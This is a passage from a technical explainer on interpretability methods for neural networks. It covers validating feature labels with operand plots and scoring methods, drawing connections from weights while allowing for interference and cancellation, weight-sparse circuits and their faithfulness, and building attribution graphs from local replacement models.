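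Some directions had a stable meaning. The team counted how often common words appeared at five levels of neuron activation. Within a single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with activation for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four datasets, which is still far more than chance would produce.

These results may not fully apply to dictionary features, which are inactive on most text, whereas BERT's neurons activate at least slightly on every sentence. But newer work has found related problems. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes couldn't tell whether a feature responded only to a narrow set of inputs or just seemed to because those inputs were common in their dataset. Liu and colleagues inserted words from the model's vocabulary into short templates and found triggers that were missing from the available examples. Neither study repeated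 the comparison across four datasets, so it is unclear how often the full illusion occurs with dictionary features.

### All 10,000 additions

With simple arithmetic, researchers can show a feature's activation on every prompt of a given form instead of choosing examples. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku every prompt of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99. For each feature, they drew an operand plot, a 100-by-100 grid with one cell for each pair of numbers, coloured by the feature's activation at the equals sign.

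If a is on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical one, some idealised features would look like this.

| The feature fires when | Pattern in the plot | Active cells out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| a is 36 | One vertical line | 100 |
| a is between 30 and 39 | One vertical band | 1,000 |
| a ends in 6 | Ten vertical lines | 1,000 |
| a ends in 6 and b ends in 9 | A grid of separate dots | 100 |
| a + b is 95 | One diagonal line | 96 |
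| a + b is between 90 and 94 | One diagonal band | 465 |
| a + b ends in 5 | Twenty parallel diagonals | 1,000 |

Vertical and horizontal stripes mean that the feature depends on only one of the numbers, and diagonal stripes mean that it depends on their sum. The width of a stripe shows how precise the feature is. Stripes spaced ten apart mean that only the last digit matters.

The plots exposed mistakes in labels that the researchers had based on text examples. They had labeled one feature "sum ends in 5", but it responds to additions in which the last digits are 6 and 9. In the text examples, correct additions of this kind are always followed by a number that ends in 5, as in "36+59=95" and "16+29=45". A problem such as 32+63 would contradict the label, because its sum also ends in 5 but it doesn't activate the feature. A panel of active examples never includes such problems. The operand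 plot makes the mistake obvious, because the feature appears as 100 dots rather than the twenty diagonals that a "sum ends in 5" feature would produce.

The wrong label would also hide a step in the computation. The "6 + 9" feature is an intermediate result that activates a separate "sum ends in 5" feature, and interventions on the circuit broadly supported this account. If both boxes had the same label, one would look redundant.

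Ameisen and colleagues explain why a step like this is necessary. A feature that receives the two numbers directly adds up a contribution from each and fires if the total is above zero:

h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c

It follows that

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

If the feature fires on 1+4 and 2+3, the left side is positive. At least one term on the right must also be positive, so the feature also fires on 1+3 or 2+4, whose sums are not 5. So no feature can detect "sum is 5" in one step. This argument doesn't rule out a "6 + 9" feature. If that feature fires on 6+9 and 16+19, it must also fire on 6+19 or 16+9, but both of these also add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

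An operand plot describes only the prompts it covers, so it provides no evidence about additions in ordinary prose or about what else the feature might respond to. Most concepts don't have a complete list of inputs, but authors can still use the same approach on a smaller scale. For a feature labelled "plural subjects", they could write 20 sentences for each combination of number (singular or plural) and role (subject or object). If the feature fires equally on plural subjects and plural objects, the label should be "plural nouns".

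### Labels written by language models

A dictionary can have millions of features, so researchers often use a language model to write the labels. This explainer model receives examples with the activations marked and returns a short description. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe several ways to score a feature's label. A model can use the label to predict the feature's activations on new text, or to judge which texts match the label (detection). A model can also write texts that fit the label, and researchers check whether the feature fires on them. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken the feature and see whether the language model's output changes as the label implies.

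The evaluation method FADE combines some of these tests into four scores. Clarity is high if texts written from the label activate the feature much more strongly than ordinary text does. Responsiveness is high if the feature activates more on natural texts that match the label than on randomly chosen ones. Purity is high if the feature rarely activates on anything else. Faithfulness measures the feature's effect on the output. A label with high clarity and low purity is correct but incomplete.

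Liu and colleagues use near misses. A model writes some prompts that should activate the feature and others that are closely related but should not. If A is the share of the first group that activates the feature and B the share of the second group that does not, the input score is

2AB / (A + B)

The addition example shows why both shares are necessary. Suppose a feature fires whenever *a* ends in 6 and *b* ends in 9, and three people propose different labels for it.

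| Label | Prompts that should activate the feature | A | Near misses | B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The sum ends in 5" | Random sums that end in 5 | 0.1 | Sums that end in 4 or 6 | 1.0 | 0.18 |
| "36 + 59" | 36 + 59 | 1.0 | Half change only a tens digit, half a last digit | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| "a ends in 6 and b ends in 9" | Random sums of this kind | 1.0 | Other last digits | 1.0 | 1.0 |

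The first label is too broad and fails on A, while the second is too narrow and fails on B. The second would still have scored 1.0 if all the near misses had changed a last digit. Because the score depends on how well the near misses are chosen, authors should publish them with the result.

Even a label that predicts a feature's activity perfectly may fit many other features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features that human experts had labelled in two models. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 features at 18 places in the models. The experts' notes on some of these features mentioned differences that the labels omitted, such as a stronger response to algebra or scientific text.

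These figures probably overstate the problem for dictionaries in general, because many of the labelled features concern grammatical number. Two features that both respond to plural nouns can also be in different layers, and a diagram that shows the layers already distinguishes them. Shared labels do more harm when they hide a difference that the diagram's argument depends on.

McCann proposes a discrimination score to detect this. A judge model receives a label and two texts, one that activates only the labelled feature and one that activates only a similar feature, and picks the text that fits the label better. If the "6 + 9" feature and a "7 + 8" feature are both labelled "sum ends in 5", the judge has no basis for choosing between 36+59 and 37+58, and the score is about 50%, the same as guessing. McCann has not yet tested the method on real labels. It would take about 32 times as many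 queries as a single detection score.

A high score also doesn't prove that the model learned the feature. McCann cites Heap and colleagues, who found that features from transformers with random weights scored similarly to those from trained ones. Hanna and colleagues consider the best way to evaluate labels an open question.

### Using weights and circuits to write labels

Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed two methods that use more than activations. WeightLens finds a transcoder feature's triggers from the weights, without a dataset or an explainer model:

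1. It compares the direction the feature reads with the model's vector for each input token and keeps the tokens that stand out.
2. It finds earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one and adds the tokens from their labels.
3. It runs the model on each of these tokens alone and keeps only those that activate the feature.

The third step is essential. For a feature in layer 20 that responds to the word "all", the closest input tokens were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activate it. A strong connection to an "all" feature in layer 18 correctly identified the word.

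WeightLens produced confirmed labels for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. In layer 18 of Gemma, its labels had an average clarity of 0.80, compared with 0.58 for Neuronpedia's. Their purity was lower (0.63 against 0.68) because testing tokens alone misses triggers that depend on context. For one feature, the method confirmed "receptor" but missed that the feature also fires on plotting code.

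CircuitLens is for features that depend on context. For each example, it calculates which earlier tokens contributed through attention and hides the rest. It then groups examples with similar contributions from earlier features and attention heads, and an explainer model describes each group and merges the descriptions. The team used this method to find the pattern in the layer 12 feature that fires on earlier references.

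The gains vary between layers. In layer 4 of Gemma, CircuitLens labels scored 0.81 for clarity, compared with 0.55 for labels from a method that used only activations. In layer 12, the scores were 0.27 and 0.17. Both methods used the strongest examples from the same large dataset. Grouping can also split a single meaning. For one feature for colour words, it put white clothes in one group and green or black containers in another, and left a grey mouse out of both.

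Average faithfulness never exceeded 0.15 in any layer, whichever method was used to generate the labels. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since changing one transcoder feature rarely has much effect on the output. Several of them also helped develop FADE, so an independent comparison would be useful. For now, a high score for a feature's triggers is not evidence for a label such as "say 'Denmark'", which describes the feature's effect on the output.

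### Writing a label that fits the evidence

1. **Decide how to sample before looking at the text.** Use at least two different kinds of dataset, such as code and fiction, and give each its own row. The same spread of activation levels works for text as for photographs, but add five examples from near the activation on the diagram's prompt.
2. **Look for the cause of each highlight.** Change one earlier word at a time and measure the activation again. If replacing "this method" with "a method" silences the feature, the label should mention the reference to something earlier.
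3. **Separate the trigger from the effect.** The "6 + 9" feature's label could be "a ends in 6 and b ends in 9 → answers ending in 5". If there is no good evidence for one half, as is often true of effects in early layers, leave it out.
4. **Use the narrowest description that covers the examples.** *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which presents a method for generating labels, has its judge model treat vague labels such as "important words" with caution. It also tells the judge not to reward labels that describe only the topic of the whole sentence.
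5. **Test the label on both sides of its boundary.** Write 20 new inputs that should activate the feature and 20 near misses, and print the two results separately, for example "fires on 18 of 20, silent on 15 of 20". If another feature in the diagram has the same label, add inputs that activate only one of the two.
6. **Put the failures in the panel.** Show at least one input that fits the label but leaves the feature silent, and one that activates the feature without fitting the label. If the failures have something in common, change the label and test it on new inputs. If they don't, add "mostly" to the label and keep that word when the label moves into the diagram.

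## Drawing connections from the weights

Once the boxes in a diagram have labels that fit the evidence, the author has to connect them. The most direct source for the arrows is the network's weights. Weights don't depend on the input, so an arrow that represents one applies to every prompt. Anyone with a copy of an artificial network can also look up every weight and its sign, whereas neuroscientists who map a brain learn which neurons connect but not how strongly.

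The difficulty is that there are far too many weights to draw, and their size is a poor guide to which ones matter.

### Pictures of the weights between two layers

The weights between two convolutional layers form an array with four dimensions: horizontal position, vertical position, input channel and output channel. A 5 × 5 grid of positions with 100 input channels and 200 output channels has 500,000 weights. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues make such arrays readable by fixing some dimensions and drawing the others.

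| Fixed | What remains | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Input channel and output channel | 25 weights, one for each position | Heat map |
| Output channel | 2,500 weights | A heat map for each important input, or one map in three colours |
| Output channel and position | 100 weights, one for each input channel | Optimised image |

A heat map shows where an input neuron excites or inhibits an output neuron, but not what either neuron responds to. Voss and colleagues therefore put an optimised image for the input at one end and one for the output at the other. Several heat maps side by side ("small multiples") show a neuron's main inputs together. For two families of related neurons, such as early and late curve detectors, the maps can form a grid with one family along each side. All the maps need the same colour scale, or a weak input will look as important as a strong one.

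The three-colour map is a quicker alternative. Non-negative matrix factorisation summarises the 100 input channels as three overlapping groups, and the red, green and blue in each cell represent the groups' weights. The map shows at a glance whether the neuron's weights have any spatial structure, though it doesn't explain what the neuron does. It also makes odd patterns easy to spot, such as the horizontal bands in the weights of the last few layers of networks that average over all positions at the end.

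An optimised image for each position shows what the weights there respond to in combination. For the car detector in InceptionV1, the upper images show windows and the lower ones contain wheels. Like a cell in an activation grid, each image blends everything the weights respond to at its position, so unrelated meanings are hard to tell apart.

Groups can also summarise a whole family of neurons. Six "high-low frequency detectors" in InceptionV1 respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other. Two groups of inputs, one for texture and one for smoothness, explain much of their weights. But a group can be polysemantic. The network also applies its activation function to neurons rather than groups, so the computation is hard to follow into the next layer. And if every neuron has its own groups, an author can't join the separate pictures into one diagram.

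### How multiplying weights can hide a connection

A diagram can skip a layer by multiplying the weights on either side of it. If neuron 1 connects to neuron 2 with a weight of 2, and neuron 2 connects to neuron 3 with a weight of 3, the expanded weight from neuron 1 to neuron 3 is 6. If several neurons in the skipped layer connect them, the expanded weight is the sum of the products along all the paths.

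Expanding the weights is useful for bottleneck layers, which squeeze many channels into a few and are often polysemantic. It can also reveal a simpler pattern. For example, one InceptionV1 neuron gets its strongest inputs from a mixture of detectors that distinguish colour from black and white. The expanded weights from one layer further back show that these inputs together detect an absence of colour in the centre.

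However, the multiplication ignores activation functions, and this can make a strong connection disappear. Voss and colleagues found this problem in a boundary detector, a neuron that responds when fine texture meets a smooth area, whichever side the texture is on. A simplified version has two middle neurons. If L and R are the amounts of fine texture on the left and right, then

A = ReLU(L − R)
B = ReLU(R − L)
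boundary = A + B

The expanded weight from L to the boundary detector is (1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) = 0, and the weight from R is also 0.

| Image | L | R | A | B | Boundary detector | Prediction from expanded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur on the left, sky on the right | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Sky on the left, fur on the right | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fur everywhere | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

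A diagram of the expanded weights would have no arrow from fine texture to the boundary detector, although the detector responds only to texture. The arrow is missing because the two paths from texture to the detector cancel in the expanded weights. They never cancel in the network itself, because ReLU sets one path to zero whenever the other is active.

Voss and colleagues suggest looking at the gradient instead, either for one example, at its largest possible value, or for many examples sorted into a few typical cases. In the simplified version, the gradient for L is +1 on the first image and −1 on the second. These average to 0 again, so the cases have to stay separate.

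The easiest solution is to draw the middle neurons. To find out when this is necessary, an author can compare each expanded weight with the sum of the absolute values of its products. Here the expanded weight is 0 and the sum is 2. A large gap means that the paths cancel in the expanded weight, though they may not cancel when the network runs.

### Why features in superposition have tangled weights

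In a transformer, features in different layers connect through the residual stream. The direct effect of one feature on another is a **virtual weight**, the inner product of the vector the first feature writes and the vector the second reads. This is the effect that stayed the same in the rotation test. If the first feature comes from a cross-layer transcoder, its vector is the sum of everything it writes before the second feature reads. Attention heads can also carry information between the two features, but their contribution varies with the attention pattern.

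Since features in superposition overlap, even unrelated ones get nonzero virtual weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied the simplest case, a network that only has to copy its input:

y = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W compresses the input features x into fewer dimensions, and Wᵀ expands them again. The virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW. Ideally, each feature would connect to itself with a weight of 1 and to all others with a weight of 0. With 100 features, this ideal matrix has a rank of 100, but if W compresses them into 20 dimensions, as in the paper's main example, the rank of WᵀW is at most 20. So if every feature's vector has length 1, the 9,900 weights between different features can't all be 0. Their root mean square is at least 0.2.

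For example, suppose that five features point in evenly spaced directions in two dimensions, 72 degrees apart. Each feature then has a weight of 1 to itself, about 0.31 to its two neighbours and about −0.81 to the other two. With a bias of −0.31, the network copies any single feature at reduced strength, and the other four outputs stay at 0. A diagram of the virtual weights has 25 arrows. Only the five that connect a feature to itself are useful, but the ten with weights of −0.81 are almost as thick.

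In this example an author could still find the useful arrows by the size of their weights. Olah and colleagues built a harder version, in which the network had to imitate a more complicated set of connections among 128 features with only 16 dimensions. Useful and useless weights then overlapped in size, as they seem to in real language models, so no threshold could separate them. Training a network twice from different random starts could help identify the useful weights. When they did this with the copying network, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the other weights had little relation between the two runs. The study is informal, and they ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

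They propose two definitions of an interference weight. The first compares each observed weight with the ideal weight, which the network would have if its features did not need to share dimensions:

observed weight = ideal weight + interference

Under the second definition, a virtual weight is interference if setting it alone to zero lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. The loss is the measure of error that training reduces.

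The definitions lead to different drawings. Suppose an observed weight is 0.7 and its ideal value is 1. Under the first definition, the interference is −0.3 and the arrow should be thicker. Under the second, the arrow stays as it is, because the network would do worse without the weight. The first definition requires knowing the ideal weights, which is rarely possible outside a toy model, so most attempts to clean up a diagram use some version of the second.

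Interference weights are still part of the network, and Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples. A figure about how a network fails on strange inputs may need to include arrows for them, even though a figure about its normal behaviour should leave them out.

### A small model with 331 million virtual weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a trained transformer. Their model has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, and about 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalisation, so every path through it is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced its MLP with a 4,096-feature transcoder and added a correction for what the transcoder missed.

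They then calculated every virtual weight. The model has 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, so there are 5,120 possible inputs. Each of the four attention heads has its own weights for what it moves and for where it attends.

| Connection | Calculation | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Input → output token | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20.97 |
| Input → feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20.97 |
| Feature → output token | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.78 |
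| Input → head → output token | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.89 |
| Input → head → feature | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.89 |
| Pairs of inputs that set a head's attention | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.86 |
| **Total** | | **about 331** |

The original parameters fully determine these 331 million virtual weights, so training can't adjust one without changing others. As a result, some virtual weights can be large even though they serve no purpose.

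Turner and colleagues found a misleading weight in the model's completion of "ACETYLCHOLINE", the name of a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" goes to the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. The model still gets the answer right because other paths give "utions" a low score. No single path ranks "E" first (the MLP path, for example, gives its highest score to "ATION"), but "E" is the only token that every path scores fairly highly.

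### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of a virtual weight. **Effectiveness** is the size of its effect on the model's output probabilities, whether good or bad. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, it is

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability that the model gives the target token. The factor p(1 − p) is tiny when the token is very unlikely, since raising the score of a hopeless candidate hardly changes the probabilities.

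**Helpfulness** is the average rise in the loss when a researcher removes the weight. For the same kind of weight, the rise on each token of text is

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + (sw if the target is the correct next token, otherwise 0)

A positive average means the weight improves the model's predictions, and a negative one means it worsens them. Both measures are in nats. An increase of 0.01 nats in the loss means the probability of the correct token falls by about 1% on average.

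The following invented numbers show how a large weight can matter less than a small one. The source is the token "IN", so s is 1 whenever the token occurs, and the averages cover only those occurrences.

| | "IN" → "utions" | "IN" → "E" |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | 1 |
| Probability of the target token | 0.00001 | 0.2 |
| How often the target is correct | Never | 20% of the time |
| Effectiveness | 0.000045 | 0.08 |
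| Helpfulness | −0.00001 | +0.065 |

The weight to "E" does harm the 80% of the time that some other token comes next, but the total gain from the remaining 20% is larger than the total harm. Most weights in the real model also help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to determine whether a weight is helpful overall. Turner and colleagues calculated effectiveness for every weight over about 537 million tokens, but could measure helpfulness only for samples of weights.

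In the real model, the weight to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness put plausible upper-case endings at the top, with "T" first and "E" second.

Large weights are not always interference. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text lead to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are very helpful. By contrast, the largest weights of a feature for the ends of French words lead to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moves these tokens down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

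Only helpful weights reached the highest levels of effectiveness across the whole model. In each of the six groups in the table above, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At lower levels, effectiveness could not separate helpful weights from harmful ones. An author can therefore trust the top of the ranking more than the middle.

### Two thick arrows that add up to nothing

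One feature in the same model responds to line breaks in blocks of code. It barely depends on a token's position in the text, even though its largest positive inputs come from position. Position reaches the feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions almost exactly offset each other (the slope between them is −0.993). Their sum is nearly constant and never exceeds about 30% of the input needed to activate the feature.

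The negative weights are more informative. Attention boosts the feature by a similar amount at line breaks and at other white space in code. The feature singles out line breaks mainly because strong negative weights from the other white-space tokens stop it from activating on them. The line break itself has only a weak weight.

Here a diagram would show two thick arrows whose combined influence barely changes, the reverse of the boundary detector, where the diagram left out a real influence. Plotting the two contributions against each other over a few hundred texts would reveal the problem, and the author could then replace both arrows with a note about a constant input.

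### Ranking arrows by coactivation

Effectiveness is too expensive to calculate for every connection in a large model. Ameisen and colleagues used a cheaper approach, which multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly its two features are active together. If V is the virtual weight from feature i to feature j, and aᵢ and aⱼ are their activations, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

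ERA = V × average of (aᵢ if aⱼ > 0, otherwise 0)

Weak activations are often polysemantic, so a second version gives more weight to occasions on which the target is strongly active. This is the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA = V × (average of aᵢaⱼ) / (average of aⱼ)

Both scores are zero for features that never fire together. For a feature that makes a model name a game, many of the largest virtual weights connected it to features with no obvious relation to games. Ranking by TWERA removed many of these and kept the sensible connections, such as the one to a feature for ultimate frisbee.

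The invented car detector from the first section shows what these scores leave out. Suppose the dataset contains only the two earlier photographs, one of the parked car and one of the car with a dog in the driver's seat.

| Ranking method | Windows | Wheels | Fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +1.0 | +1.5 | −2.0 |
| ERA | +1.0 | +0.75 | −0.5 |
| TWERA | +2.0 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Average effect, measured by removing the connection | +1.0 | +0.75 | −2.0 |

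Fur has the largest weight and the largest effect, because without it the car detector would fire on both photographs. Yet ERA and TWERA both rank it last. When fur fully inhibits the detector, the detector's activation is zero, so the photograph adds nothing to either score. The more completely one feature inhibits another, the less these scores reflect the inhibition.

Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating what the target's activation would have been without the connection, including cases in which the target would have switched on. This let their method identify the white-space tokens that suppress the line-break feature. Otherwise, they found their method about as effective as expected attribution, and they advise against making much of the difference.

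TWERA can also make the opposite error, giving a high score to a tiny virtual weight if the source is active enough. A weight of 0.02 outranks a weight of 1 if its source is 100 times as active when the target fires. Such an arrow may mainly show that the two features occur in the same texts. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues printed the raw virtual weight alongside the TWERA score.

Restricting the diagram to a narrow subject also reduces interference. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible problems. Most of the remaining connections made sense when compared with the features' operand plots, and they showed that the route through the "6 + 9" feature is one case of a general pattern. Attribution graphs restrict the diagram further, to a single prompt, which was a major reason for developing them.

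### How many arrows are left

If most virtual weights are interference, removing them might leave a diagram small enough to read. Turner and colleagues tested this by deleting weights from their one-layer model, starting with the least effective, and measuring the loss on held-out text.

| Weights deleted | Weights left (millions) | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 | 0.01 |
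| 85% | 50 | 0.07 |

Deleting the smallest weights first did far more damage at every step. The only exception was among negative weights from features to output tokens.

But 50 million arrows is still about 17 times the original model's parameter count. Cutting the weights to 1%, roughly the size of the original model, badly hurt performance. A better ranking would probably not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, so there is some reason to include nearly half the arrows in the diagram.

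An author who accepts a little less accuracy can draw fewer arrows. The most helpful 2.43% of weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample, which would mean about 8 million arrows. Reaching 99% takes 13.6% of the weights. These estimates come from removing one weight at a time, and removing many together could have other effects.

Turner and colleagues blame the choice of units. If the model treats all French tokens alike, for instance, a node for "French token" could replace thousands of arrows with one. They also note that some of their transcoder features are polysemantic and that the attention heads probably are too. In 2021, *Visualizing Weights* left open how much of a network's behaviour depends on the long tail of small weights. At least in this model, much of the behaviour depends on them, and a complete diagram of the weights is not feasible even for a single layer.

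### Models trained with few weights

Researchers can also train a network that has few connections from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each arrow in a diagram of such a model represents one of the model's own weights, so drawing it doesn't require multiplying matrices or training a transcoder.

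The circuit for a task was the smallest set of nodes found that still performed the task when every other node was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar loss.

One circuit determines whether quoted text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another records which kind it is. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. With so few connections to check, an author might find the circuit from the weights alone.

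Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the complete model makes this mistake, and so do ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting this surprising error makes the diagram much more convincing than tidiness alone would.

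The method has serious limits. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Circuits for harder tasks still contain polysemantic nodes, and Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied by hand partly because they looked simple. Even the main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model. However, a later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a person can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

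### Real weights, wrong circuit

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, which looked easy to interpret. But some of these circuits did not match what the complete model was doing.

A small circuit that performs a task is weak evidence that the model contains a mechanism for it. Drori searched for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", as in "when leo went to the woods, is". No model would learn this from ordinary stories, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10.

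In the circuit for "he" and "she", an attention head spreads its attention evenly over the text, but in the complete model it attends strongly to the name. The circuit can do without this step only because it kept nodes that respond almost exclusively to names. A diagram of the circuit would therefore omit an important part of the model's method. Other nodes have different meanings in the circuit and the complete model. One detects questions in the circuit, but in the complete model its activation at the end of a sentence does not indicate whether the sentence is a question.

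The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, where choosing the gender opposite to the second name works just as well. Many of the circuits used this shortcut and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those same-gender sentences, so it can't have relied on the shortcut.

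Every arrow in these diagrams represents a real weight. The search went wrong because it could choose which nodes to switch off, and with enough nodes it can find a combination that produces the right answers by a new route. Drori concludes that the search method is at fault, not the training of sparse models. The two studies also treated deleted nodes differently, which may matter. Drori fixed them at zero, which gave smaller circuits, but suspects that using average activations would have given more faithful circuits with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues used averages. They also showed that their circuits are necessary, since deleting only the circuit severely harms performance on the task, but they do not regard their test as a complete measure of faithfulness.

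### Which arrows to draw

The first step is to choose the figure's scope, because the weights of a whole model will not fit. One node with its main inputs and outputs is manageable, as is a set of features that are active on a narrow subject. The title should state this limit, since "connections between features active on two-digit addition" is a much narrower claim than "how the model adds".

The choice of ranking depends on what the author can afford to calculate.

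| Model | Rank the arrows by | Then check |
|---|---|---|
| Vision model with interpretable channels | Weight | Cancellation in any layer that the diagram skips |
| Small language model | Effectiveness | Helpfulness of each arrow in the figure |
| Large language model with transcoders | TWERA, with the virtual weight printed beside it | Inhibitory links, by removing them one at a time |
| Model trained with sparse weights | Effect on the task when removed | Whether each node behaves the same way in the complete model |

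Ranking all arrows together by coactivation can remove every inhibitory one and leave a diagram in which features only activate one another. Ranking excitatory and inhibitory arrows separately, and keeping some of each, avoids this. If the inhibitory scores are unreliable, an alternative is to take the largest negative weights as candidates and measure how removing them changes the target.

The cutoff will be somewhat arbitrary. Turner and colleagues found that effectiveness declines gradually over many orders of magnitude, with no gap between effective and ineffective weights. The caption should therefore give the share of total effectiveness that the visible arrows represent, for example "the 12 arrows shown account for 80% of the effectiveness of this token's 4,096 direct weights". It should also name the largest weight that the figure leaves out, so that a reader who later finds the connection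 from "IN" to "utions" in the model knows that the author saw it and why it is missing.

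## Drawing the computation on one prompt

A diagram of the weights has to hold for every input, so even a one-layer model needed tens of millions of arrows. On any single prompt, nearly all features are inactive and their arrows contribute nothing. An attribution graph leaves those features out and shows how the active ones led to a single output token.

Ameisen and colleagues introduce the method with the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer research model completes with "DAG". Their graph shows a substitute model built to behave identically to the original on this prompt. Most possible errors in the graph come from how they build the substitute.

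### Building the substitute

The first step is to build the replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces every MLP and attention runs as usual. Small transcoder errors in early layers change the inputs to later layers. The transcoder wasn't trained on such inputs, so the errors grow. This is one reason the match rate is only about 50%, as mentioned in the first section. The test was fairly hard, since Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model answered correctly but with a probability below 80%.

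A graph of a substitute that gives the wrong answer would explain nothing. The second step therefore runs the original model on the prompt and copies three things from that run:

1. **The attention patterns.** Each head keeps the proportions it used in the original, whatever happens elsewhere in the substitute.
2. **The normalisation denominators.** Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model divides the stream by a measure of its overall size. The substitute treats this divisor as a constant.
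3. **The errors.** For each layer and token, the substitute adds back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version.

The result is the local replacement model, whose activations and outputs on this prompt all match the original model's exactly. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point but diverges from it elsewhere. Changing even one word of the prompt requires a new local replacement model and a new graph.

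### Four kinds of node

**Feature nodes** represent one feature at one token. A feature that fires on both "Digital" and "Analytics" gets two nodes.

**Token nodes** represent the words of the prompt as they enter the model.

**Error nodes** represent what the transcoder missed at one layer and token. They have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because nobody knows what produced the missing part.

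**Output nodes** represent candidates for the next token. Hanna and colleagues' tool includes the ten most likely candidates, or fewer if a smaller number covers 95% of the probability.

### Arrows that add up

The arrow from a source s to a target t stands for

contribution = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the source's activation and w is the virtual weight from s to t on this prompt. In the previous section, virtual weights left out attention because it varies with the input. Here the attention patterns are fixed, so w can include every route from s to t that doesn't pass through another feature.

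Suppose that a "Digital" feature has an activation of 5 and that two attention heads carry information from "Digital" to the last token. The first head draws 60% of its information from "Digital", and each unit it moves adds 0.5 to the input of a feature that promotes words starting with D. The second head draws 20% from "Digital", and each unit adds 1. The virtual weight is (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.5, and the arrow stands for 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. If the first head had drawn only 10% from "Digital", the arrow would have shrunk to 1.25, with the same features and the same weights. (The numbers are invented.)

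The values on the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. They do so because the residual stream is the sum of the outputs of earlier parts of the model, and once attention and normalisation are fixed, every step between one feature and the next multiplies by a constant. If the D feature receives 2.5 from "Digital", 1.0 from other features, 0.7 from error nodes and −0.2 from an inhibitory feature, its input is 4.0.

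The feature then applies a threshold. Its activation equals its input above the threshold and is zero below it. The D feature has a threshold of 2 and an input of 4.0, so its activation is 4.0. "Digital" contributes 2.5 of that input. Removing it would leave 1.5, which is below the threshold, so the activation would drop by the full 4.0 to zero. The arrows correctly divide the activation among its sources, but they don't show what a large change would do.

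Calculating the arrows into each target node takes one backward pass through the model. Since longer prompts activate more features, Hanna and colleagues' tool traces at most 7,500 feature nodes by default. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues also trace only the most influential nodes and count the rest as errors.

### The paths to "DAG"

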